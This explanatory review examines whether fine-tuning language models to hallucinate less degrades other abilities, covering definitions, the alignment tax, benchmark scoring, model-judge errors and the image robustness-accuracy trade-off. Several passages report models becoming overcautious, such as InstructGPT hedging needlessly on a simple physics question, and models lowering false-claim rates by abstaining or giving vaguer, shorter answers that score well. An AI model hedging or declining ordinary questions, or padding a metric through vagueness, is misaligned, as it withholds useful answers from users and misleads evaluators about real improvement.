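# Does fine-tuning a language model to hallucinate less make it worse at other tasks?

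## Hallucination, fine-tuning and the costs they may trade

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Sometimes the text is fluent and plausible but false, which researchers call a hallucination. One common remedy is fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts an existing model's behaviour, in this case so that it makes fewer false statements. This training can also change how well the model follows instructions, solves mathematics problems, writes code or recalls facts, so developers want to know whether reducing hallucinations makes the model worse at other tasks.

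Even within one study, the effect on chat quality can depend on how training rewards accuracy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, in separate runs with two rewards for factual accuracy. Before training, 61.9% of the factual claims in the model's long answers were false or unsupported. Training with VeriScore, which rewards the share of claims that web documents support, reduced this to 40.6%. Training with an all-or-nothing reward, given only when a checker finds no contradiction anywhere in the answer, reduced it to 37.5%. On AlpacaEval, a chat-quality test judged by another language model, VeriScore training lowered the score from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it only to 53.9. The run with the larger gain in accuracy therefore had the smaller loss in quality,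 which is hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off between the two.

### What counts as a hallucination

The term "hallucination" entered language technology through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the input document does not support, even if it happens to be true. With general-purpose models, it came to include any fluent statement that is wrong about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and gives an example in which whether a reply is a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. A supplied passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is correct about the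 world but counts as a hallucination when checked against the passage.

An error that contradicts a supplied text is usually called an *intrinsic* hallucination. If an article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations and a summary says it beat them, anyone with the article can catch the error. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature (it was Jon Fosse), no supplied text contradicts it. Most authors call this kind of error *extrinsic*, but they disagree on what the word covers. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define it as inconsistency with the training data. By their definition, a model whose data ends in 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. Its answer is out of date, which they class as a factuality problem. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine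 Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same word for anything false about the real world.

In practice, researchers tend to measure hallucination against facts about the world rather than against the training data. Chen and colleagues also define extrinsic hallucination relative to the training data, but they measure it by checking claims against retrieved documents, which is far easier than searching all of that data.

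Broader definitions of hallucination make this question harder to answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, include "faithfulness hallucinations", where the output fails to follow the user's instructions. Instruction following is also one of the abilities that fine-tuning might damage, so under that definition the same failure could be counted both as a hallucination and as a loss of another ability.

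A hallucination rate also needs a stated unit. It can be the share of claims that are false or unsupported, or the share of answers that contain at least one such claim. If a biography makes ten claims and gets one date wrong, the rate is 10% by claim and 100% by answer.

### What fine-tuning changes

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Pretraining sets these weights by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that pretraining alone produces falsehoods, even if the text contains no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not absorbed them can only guess. By the paper's analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a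 base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's pretrained weights using a much smaller and more selective set of examples than pretraining. Largely the same weights are used for every task, so an update meant to stop the model from inventing birthdays can also affect its algebra.

The main methods differ in what they use as a training signal:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** uses example prompts with good responses, and trains the model to predict each next token of the response.
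- **Preference training** uses pairs of responses in which a person or program has marked one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular version, makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own answers, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, to stop the model drifting far from its starting point.

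Low-rank adapters (LoRA) work with any of these methods. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a correction added to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a correction of rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Fine-tuning does not make a model more accurate by default. Controlled studies reviewed in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that fine-tuning on facts the base model did not know increases hallucination. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual queries. The base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each, because they gave most of their wrong answers low probabilities. Post-training multiplied these high-confidence errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the calibration error (the average gap between a model's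 confidence and its accuracy) from 0.018 to 0.262. Anti-hallucination fine-tuning that starts from an ordinary chat model may therefore partly undo what earlier fine-tuning did.

### The alignment tax in early assistants

Around 2021, before most current methods existed, researchers began to speak of an "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested for one with two mild interventions. They either placed a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen exemplary conversations before each query or trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there. On Python coding tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, both interventions lowered scores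 slightly at every model size. Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps: supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, training a reward model on human rankings, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the reinforcement learning step lowered scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text reduced all of these losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the other three scores stayed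 below GPT-3's. Raising the KL penalty worked less well because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the DROP or SQuAD scores. The training rewarded whatever the labellers preferred, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the loss, if any, came from hallucinating less.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured how RLHF changed the other abilities of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while commonsense scores rose at first and then fell. LoRA, early stopping and several penalties all reduced these losses, but they also lowered the reward. A simple method, averaging the model's weights from before and after the training, gave the best compromise.

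These models are old and weak by the standards of 2026, so their numbers should not be applied to current ones. The concept is still in use, and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the loss as the reference model's mean score over a set of general benchmarks minus the trained model's mean score. A mean can hide a loss concentrated in a few benchmarks. In the VeriScore run, the average over ten benchmarks fell only from 61.6 to 59.6, although AlpacaEval dropped by 12.5 points.

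### What "trade-off" can mean

The question is whether fine-tuning that lowers a model's hallucination rate also lowers its general performance (its scores on tasks the training did not target), and whether the anti-hallucination component of the training causes the loss. The answer "yes, there is a trade-off" could mean any of three claims, which need very different evidence.

**The scores moved in opposite directions in one run.** Measuring the same model before and after training can establish this if the change is larger than chance would produce. Chen and colleagues' VeriScore run is an example. But the result comes from one combination of reward, data and stopping point, and another combination might avoid the decline.

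**The scores move in opposite directions whenever a setting is increased.** Showing this requires testing several values of the setting with everything else fixed, preferably with repeated runs on more than one model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives a partial example by varying λ, the strength of an adapter trained toward human preferences. The results at the lowest and highest values of λ are as follows.

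| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, λ = 0 → 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, λ = 0 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.29 → 61.07 (+6.78) | 56.37 → 61.05 (+4.68) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.01 → 54.74 (−2.27) | 82.22 → 65.50 (−16.72) |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.78 → 60.01 (+0.23) | 71.39 → 69.31 (−2.08) |
| CMMLU (general knowledge, Chinese) | 47.56 → 48.04 (+0.48) | 81.84 → 80.49 (−1.35) |

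Truthfulness scores rose and mathematics scores fell in both models, which looks like a trade-off. But Qwen lost about seven times as many points on GSM8K as Llama did, for a smaller gain on TruthfulQA, and Llama's knowledge scores did not fall at all. Two end points also don't show how scores changed in between, and the commonsense scores in Lin and colleagues' experiment suggest that the change may not be steady. TruthfulQA is also an unreliable measure, since Bang and colleagues found wrong reference answers in it and signs that it has leaked into training data.

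**No method can improve both.** This is the strongest claim. No number of failed attempts can establish it, because the next method might succeed. Proving it requires an argument that covers every method in some stated class, and a single counterexample in that class would refute it.

Yona and colleagues come closest to making this claim, as a conjecture about factual questions. They argue that models cannot distinguish their true answers from their false ones well enough to remove errors without also withholding correct answers, a loss they call a "utility tax". In their simulation, a model answers every question and gets 25% wrong. Its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.71, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer has a 71% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% would be guessing. To bring errors down to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct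 answers, or 390 of the 750 it got right out of 1,000 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85, the highest they found in the literature, the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only above 0.95.

Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, since a system that looks up a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Such a system has very little use, though, and they also cite formal results in which a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones. Yona and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the trade-off. One is to put more facts into the model, which they credit with most of the progress so far. The other is to have the model express doubt. This depends partly on redefining hallucination to cover only confident errors, so that a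 wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts.

The utility tax concerns answering or declining factual questions, so it does not imply that a model must get worse at code. Yona and colleagues treat effects on other tasks as a separate question for experiments to settle. They also complain that many claimed reductions in hallucination only move a model along an existing tradeoff between errors and utility, for example by making it refuse more, and they ask for evidence of higher utility at the same error rate.

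Chen and colleagues' results with two rewards show that one bad training run is weak evidence about the limits of fine-tuning. The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward made fewer false claims than the one trained with VeriScore and scored higher on AlpacaEval. A model is on the trade-off frontier if no other tested model is at least as good on both measures and better on one, so the VeriScore model was not on it. The original Qwen3-8B was not on it either, because a version that Chen and colleagues trained by SFT on the most factual of its own answers made slightly fewer false claims (60.9% against 61.9%) and scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval (55.7 against 54.7), though gaps of one point may be due to chance.

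### Where a cost could come from

A lower benchmark score can have quite different causes, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

New training can disturb the weights that held old facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 percentage points from its peak during training. Training only the attention layers reduced the drop to 0.9 points. The data was not designed to reduce hallucination, so fine-tuning itself can cause this kind of drop.

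Fine-tuning can make a model more cautious, so that it keeps its knowledge but answers fewer questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After training, it declines 30 that it would have got wrong and 10 that it would have got right. Wrong answers fall from 40 to 10, and right answers fall from 60 to 50. An accuracy benchmark that scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as an error, will record a ten-point loss, although the model has forgotten nothing. Experimenters can tell caution from lost knowledge by forcing the model to guess, which in this example would bring its right answers back to 60.

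Training a model to be cautious can also make it hedge on questions that don't call for caution. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there were too many factors to predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility.

A model can lower its share of false claims by giving shorter or vaguer answers. If asked for someone's birthday, it is less likely to be wrong if it says "sometime in autumn" than "September 30", but the answer is less useful. Chen and colleagues saw this in their VeriScore model, which drifted toward general statements that were trivially true. Their own reward also produced overly short answers when the KL penalty was too weak. Forcing the model to guess does not help to diagnose this problem, because the model never declined to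 answer. Counting the correct claims per answer does help, because if that number holds steady while the false claims disappear, the model has removed only its errors.

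## How hallucination and general performance are scored

To judge whether fine-tuning a model to hallucinate less made it worse at other tasks, we need to score both its hallucination and its performance on those tasks. Researchers compute each score in several ways, and the choice can change the size or even the direction of the measured effect.

### Short factual answers

The simplest tests use questions that have one short answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used one, SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions. A grading model compares each reply with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Replies such as "I don't know" count as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two, but they estimate that about 3% of the questions are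 faulty.

Benchmarks differ in which replies they count as wrong answers and which as abstentions. One SimpleQA example asks which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match. A reply that names the right player and adds that another one may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", counts as incorrect. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tell their grader to record an abstention whenever a reply states that the model doesn't know the answer, even if it then suggests two names. Training a model to hedge could therefore improve its score more on one benchmark than on the other.

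After sorting the replies, researchers divide the number of incorrect ones by a total to get a hallucination rate. Chen and colleagues divide by all questions. Jackson and colleagues divide by the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Here are two invented models, each answering 100 questions:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Rate over all questions | Rate over questions not answered correctly |
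|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 75% |
| Model B | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 50% |

Model A hallucinates less than model B if we divide wrong answers by all questions, but more if we divide them by the questions each model did not answer correctly. Suppose A and B are the same model before and after fine-tuning. A paper could truthfully report that the hallucination rate fell from 75% to 50%, even though the model now gives ten more wrong answers and forty fewer right ones.

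The choice of measure can also change which real model appears to hallucinate less. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 60.8% of all questions wrongly and o1-mini 63.4%, so GPT-4o is slightly better by that measure. GPT-4o is much worse when only the questions that each model failed to answer correctly are counted. It gave a wrong answer to 98% of those because it almost never abstained, while o1-mini gave a wrong answer to 69%.

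Some authors divide by the number of questions attempted instead. Chen and colleagues' results on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, show how much the choice of denominator matters. The table compares Qwen3-8B before and after training with their all-or-nothing reward, using rates recalculated from the published figures.

| Incorrect answers as a share of | Before | After | Relative reduction |
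|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 89.5% | 32.7% | 63% |
| Questions attempted | 77.7% | 59.8% | 23% |

The last row improves least because the model removed most of its errors by declining to answer, and it was still wrong on most of the questions it attempted. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 44.4%, which is the difference in percentage points between 71.2 and 26.8.

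A hallucination rate should therefore always come with the shares of correct answers and abstentions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7% because Llama abstained more often.

Accuracy has a similar problem. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) notes that accuracy over all questions favours guessing, while accuracy over attempted questions favours declining. Wei and colleagues combine the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean, which equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the total number of questions and the number attempted. By this formula, a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% can therefore raise its expected score with a guess that has only a 21% chance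 of being right, so the F-score still encourages a good deal of guessing.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* uses a third definition, in which a hallucination is an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The experimenters ask the original model each question several times, with different example questions in the prompt. They treat a fact as known only if the model gets it right every time, and they keep some known facts out of the training data for testing. This definition suits research on forgetting, but the original model scores close to zero because the test includes only facts it already knew, so the measure can show harm but hardly any improvement. It also counts a lost fact as a hallucination, while most other authors would count it as a loss of general performance.

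### Long answers

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for scoring hallucination that most later work adapts. The model being tested writes biographies, and a language model splits each one into "atomic facts", short statements that carry one piece of information each. Scoring whole sentences would be less precise, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. For each atomic fact, the program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a language model judges whether they support it. A biography's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and the tested model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it did not decline to write.

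Leaving refusals out of FActScore can raise a model's score. The 2023 version of ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests and had a FActScore of 58.3%. If each refusal had counted as zero, it would have scored 50.0%.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extended the method to other kinds of writing. Their program extracts only verifiable claims, skipping advice, opinions and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim and has a language model judge the claim against up to ten results.

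Both methods measure whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against the search results, 55% were supported, only 2.8% were contradicted, and 42% were inconclusive. Some inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed "systematic review", and others included details that the search results didn't mention. VeriScore counts all inconclusive claims as unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a search-based system, and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. Ten were not factual errors by the system, because the statement was subjective or irrelevant, Wikipedia was wrong, or the annotator had made a mistake.

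The share of supported claims is a form of precision, and a model can raise its precision by saying less. As *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out, an answer with a single correct fact scores 100%. FActScore has an optional penalty for this, which by default applies to answers with fewer than ten facts. VeriScore instead combines precision with a measure of how much the answer tells the reader. If an answer makes *C* claims, of which *S* are supported, then

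precision *P* = *S* / *C*

recall *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*K* is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. Suppose *K* is 20. An answer with five claims, all supported, has 100% precision but only 25% recall, so it scores 40%. An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has 80% precision and 100% recall, so it scores 89%.

The result depends heavily on *K*. Bang and colleagues cite results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at *K* = 64 and 66.4 at *K* = 178. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the compared models' answers, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. With either method, adding a model whose answers contain many claims can change every other model's score.

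Raw counts of claims avoid this difficulty. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with their all-or-nothing reward, the average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the reduction, about 16 claims per biography, was in false claims.

Papers also differ in how they average these counts. If one answer has two false claims out of 20 and another has three out of four, their error rates are 10% and 75%, which average to 42.5%. Pooling all the claims gives 5 false out of 24, or 20.8%. The pooled rate is lower because pooling gives more weight to long answers instead of weighting every answer equally.

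FActScore's original definition averages each answer's share of supported facts, but *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes a pooled score, which divides all supported facts by all facts. Chen and colleagues report biography error rates of 76.2% before training and 45.8% after it. Pooling their claim counts gives 70.7% and 36.8%. The relative reduction is 40% by the reported rates and 48% by the pooled ones, so a reader comparing two papers should check that both calculated the score the same way.

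### What the general benchmarks test

To look for side effects, researchers run the model on benchmarks that the training did not target. The table describes the most common ones. Its last column gives the average change from the original model, in percentage points, across eight models fine-tuned for factuality. Chen and colleagues made these by training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B in four ways each: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with two different rewards.

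| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended user requests | A model judge compares the reply with a reference model's reply | −2.3 |
| IFEval | About 500 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a word limit | A program checks compliance | −1.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics | Multiple choice, four options | −0.9 |
| MMLU | School and professional knowledge in 57 subjects | Multiple choice, four options | not tested |
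| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | Multiple choice, up to ten options | not tested |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | Final answer must match | −0.6 |
| BBH | 23 varied reasoning tasks that earlier models found hard | Multiple choice or exact match | −0.4 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | The code must pass tests | +0.3 |

Scores for judged chat quality and instruction following fell the most. Scores on ArenaHard, another chat benchmark with a model judge, fell in all eight models, by an average of 1.7 points. Much of the average loss on AlpacaEval came from one model, the Qwen3-8B trained with VeriScore, and without it the average loss would be 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues stopped training if any benchmark score fell by more than 10%, so longer training might have done more damage.

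A plausible reason for this order is that chat judges score long answers on relevance, helpfulness and completeness, and factuality training makes those answers shorter, vaguer or more hesitant. Instructions about length and format apply to the same text. Chen and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code scores held steady because the training data contained little of either, and because those tasks depend more on structured reasoning than on recalling facts.

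Most of these benchmarks also score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for it. GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval and BBH are among the nine that give none. Chen and colleagues therefore ran PopQA and GPQA twice, once allowing models to abstain and once requiring them to guess.

The same benchmark can also test different abilities in different papers. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) give the model five retrieved passages with each PopQA question, so their scores partly reflect how well it reads them. Chen and colleagues give their model no passages, so their scores reflect what it remembers.

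### How a score can hide a loss

If a model scores near chance before fine-tuning, its score will fall only slightly even if it loses all the knowledge being tested. Suppose it can answer 8% of the questions on a four-option test and picks at random on the rest. It will score about 31%. If fine-tuning erases all of that knowledge, it will still score about 25%, a fall of only six points.

Scores on tests without answer options can be as low as zero, so a small change in points can be a large proportional change. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's ArenaHard score from 12.6 to 8.2, a drop of only 4.4 points but more than a third of the original score.

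At the other end of the scale, a model that solves nearly every problem may get somewhat worse at algebra and still solve the easy problems, so the loss will show up only on the few hard ones. On GSM8K, DPO lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 92.8 to 90.8. This two-point drop raised the error rate by more than a quarter, from 7.2% to 9.2%. A benchmark is most sensitive when many of its questions are near the limit of what the original model can do.

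An average over benchmarks can hide a large fall in one of them, as in the VeriScore run, and can even rise if other scores improve enough. With the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-8B's average over ten benchmarks rose from 61.6 to 62.2, mainly because BBH gained 4.0 points and HumanEval 2.6. Scores fell on all three instruction-following benchmarks, by 2.0 points on IFEval and 0.8 each on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. These losses may be due to chance, but the average doesn't show them. Xu and colleagues summarise their results as one factual average and one general average, both measured relative to a plain fine-tune, so a value of zero doesn't mean that the model kept all the abilities of the original.

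### Errors by model judges

Language models do most of the scoring described so far, and they make mistakes, partly because the task is hard. In *NewsBench* (2026), agreement among experts who checked claims in AI-written news was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, for example whether the evidence was enough to say that "most states" hold some view.

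Recent measurements of model judges vary widely with the task:

| Source | What the judge did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ElementCheck* (2026) | Checked claims in long texts | 71–75% balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance |
| *Averaging Bias* (2026) | Checked sentences of summaries against the source document | Qwen3-32B wrong on 10–14%; Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29% |
| *HalluHard* (2026) | Checked claims from ten answers | About 88% agreement with people |
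| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) | Checked claims made by a search system | 80–95% agreement with people |

Chen and colleagues also used Qwen3-32B to compute their training rewards. In the search study, Grok 4.1 Fast marked fewer claims as unsupported than the other judges did, so papers that use different judges can report different hallucination rates for the same answers.

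Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such errors distort a measured rate. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and *q*₀ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If the true share of correct answers is *θ*, the share that the judge reports will on average be

*p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)

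Take their example of a judge with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7. If fine-tuning raises the true share of correct claims from 40% to 60%, this judge will report a rise from 54% to 66%. The real improvement of 20 points shrinks to 12. Solving the equation for *θ* recovers the true values:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

To use this correction, researchers need people to label a sample of answers so that they can estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow the uncertainty to a ten-point range, which would be precise enough to confirm a large fall in hallucination but not a two-point change.

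The problem is harder if fine-tuning changes the judge's error rates. Suppose 60% of claims are correct both before and after training, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones each time. The new model phrases its claims more vaguely, so the judge now accepts 40% of the false ones instead of 30%. The reported share of correct claims rises from 66% to 70%, although accuracy hasn't improved. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming without justification that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. Most claims of "no degradation" are based on such near ties.

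Chat judges have their own biases, mostly about style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models judge pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and one in plain prose. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a subset of 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

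As judges, Llama 3.3-70B favoured longer answers (+0.44) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones (−0.12). The order of the answers hardly affected the results, though it had been a serious problem with earlier judges. The best combination of judge and prompting method that Soumik tested matched human preferences only 71% of the time.

Factuality training often changes the length and formatting of answers, so a lower chat score may partly reflect the judge's preference for a certain length or format. AlpacaEval has a length-controlled score, and ArenaHard has one that adjusts for style. In Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing run, AlpacaEval answers became shorter, but the score barely moved even without the length adjustment (59.4 to 59.3), so length bias doesn't seem to explain that result.

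### Putting a price on wrong answers

Some benchmarks combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one number by subtracting points for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. With *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers to *n* questions,

score = (*c* − *p* × *i*) / *n*

A model that is right with probability *q* can expect *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) points from answering. This is more than it would get by abstaining only if *q* is greater than *p* / (1 + *p*). Kalai and colleagues start from the other end. They choose a confidence threshold *t*, above which the model should answer, and set the penalty to

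*p* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A confidence threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2, which appears to be a mistake), and 90% gives 9. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

The penalty for wrong answers can determine which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o scores higher if the penalty is below about 0.38, and Claude scores higher above that. A low penalty might be reasonable for a trivia game, but a pharmacist checking doses would want a very high one.

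Jackson and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer to 1 and multiply the score by 100. Claude 4.1 Opus came first among 36 models with a score of 4.8, although it answered only 36% of questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly but gave wrong answers to about 49%, so it scored about −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. They suggest that a future version might lower the penalty to 0.5.

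The penalty thus usually reflects the benchmark designer's view of how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would take into account real-world harms, but that these depend on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adapt to it and developers can test several thresholds.

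For some fine-tunes, the exact penalty for wrong answers hardly matters. On PopQA, Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing training lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of correct answers by about 2.4 points and its rate of wrong answers by 44.4 points when the model was allowed to abstain. The trained model therefore scores higher than the original if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.05, or a twentieth of the credit for a right one.

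Penalty scores don't measure lost coding ability or worse chat. Including those would require another weighting, such as how many AlpacaEval points one fewer false claim is worth, and users will disagree about that even more than about the penalty. Reporting hallucination and general performance separately lets users choose their own weighting.

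## The robustness versus accuracy trade-off

The idea that a more reliable model must be worse at something else comes partly from research on image classifiers, mostly from 2018 to 2020. Researchers found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a photograph. When they trained classifiers to resist such changes, the classifiers often became less accurate on ordinary photographs. The same concern now comes up in work on hallucination. For example, in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) add random noise to a model's internal activations and ask how the intensity of the noise affects a trade-off between robustness and task performance.

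A theorem from the image research proves that such a trade-off can be unavoidable. Its relevance to hallucination depends on its assumptions.

### How robust training lowered accuracy

The usual way to make a classifier robust was adversarial training. At each step, a program searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the changed images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied how much the program could change each pixel, as a fraction of the pixel's full range.

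| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, standard training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

Training against larger changes lowered ordinary accuracy more. For the largest changes, leaving half of the training images unaltered brought ordinary accuracy back up to 84.72%, but accuracy under attack fell to 37.56%. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce.

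*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) describes a similar pattern in models without robust training. Among 18 classifiers of ImageNet photographs, the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool.

### A case where the trade-off is unavoidable

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues invented a simple task. Each example has a label *y*, which is either +1 or −1, and the classifier has to predict it from two kinds of evidence:

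- One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p*, and −*y* otherwise.
- Each of *d* weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and variance 1, where *η* is small.

Suppose *p* is 0.95, *d* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, so one alone is almost useless. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for ordinary accuracy will therefore rely on the average and largely ignore the strong feature, which matches the label only 95% of the time.

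If an adversary can change every feature by up to 2*η*, or 0.06, the strong feature still keeps its sign, because it is always +1 or −1. But the adversary can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, so the average gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this problem. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − *δ*, then against an adversary who can change each feature by 2*η* or more,

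robust accuracy ≤ *δp* / (1 − *p*)

where robust accuracy means accuracy under the worst change the adversary can make. With *p* = 0.95 and *δ* = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

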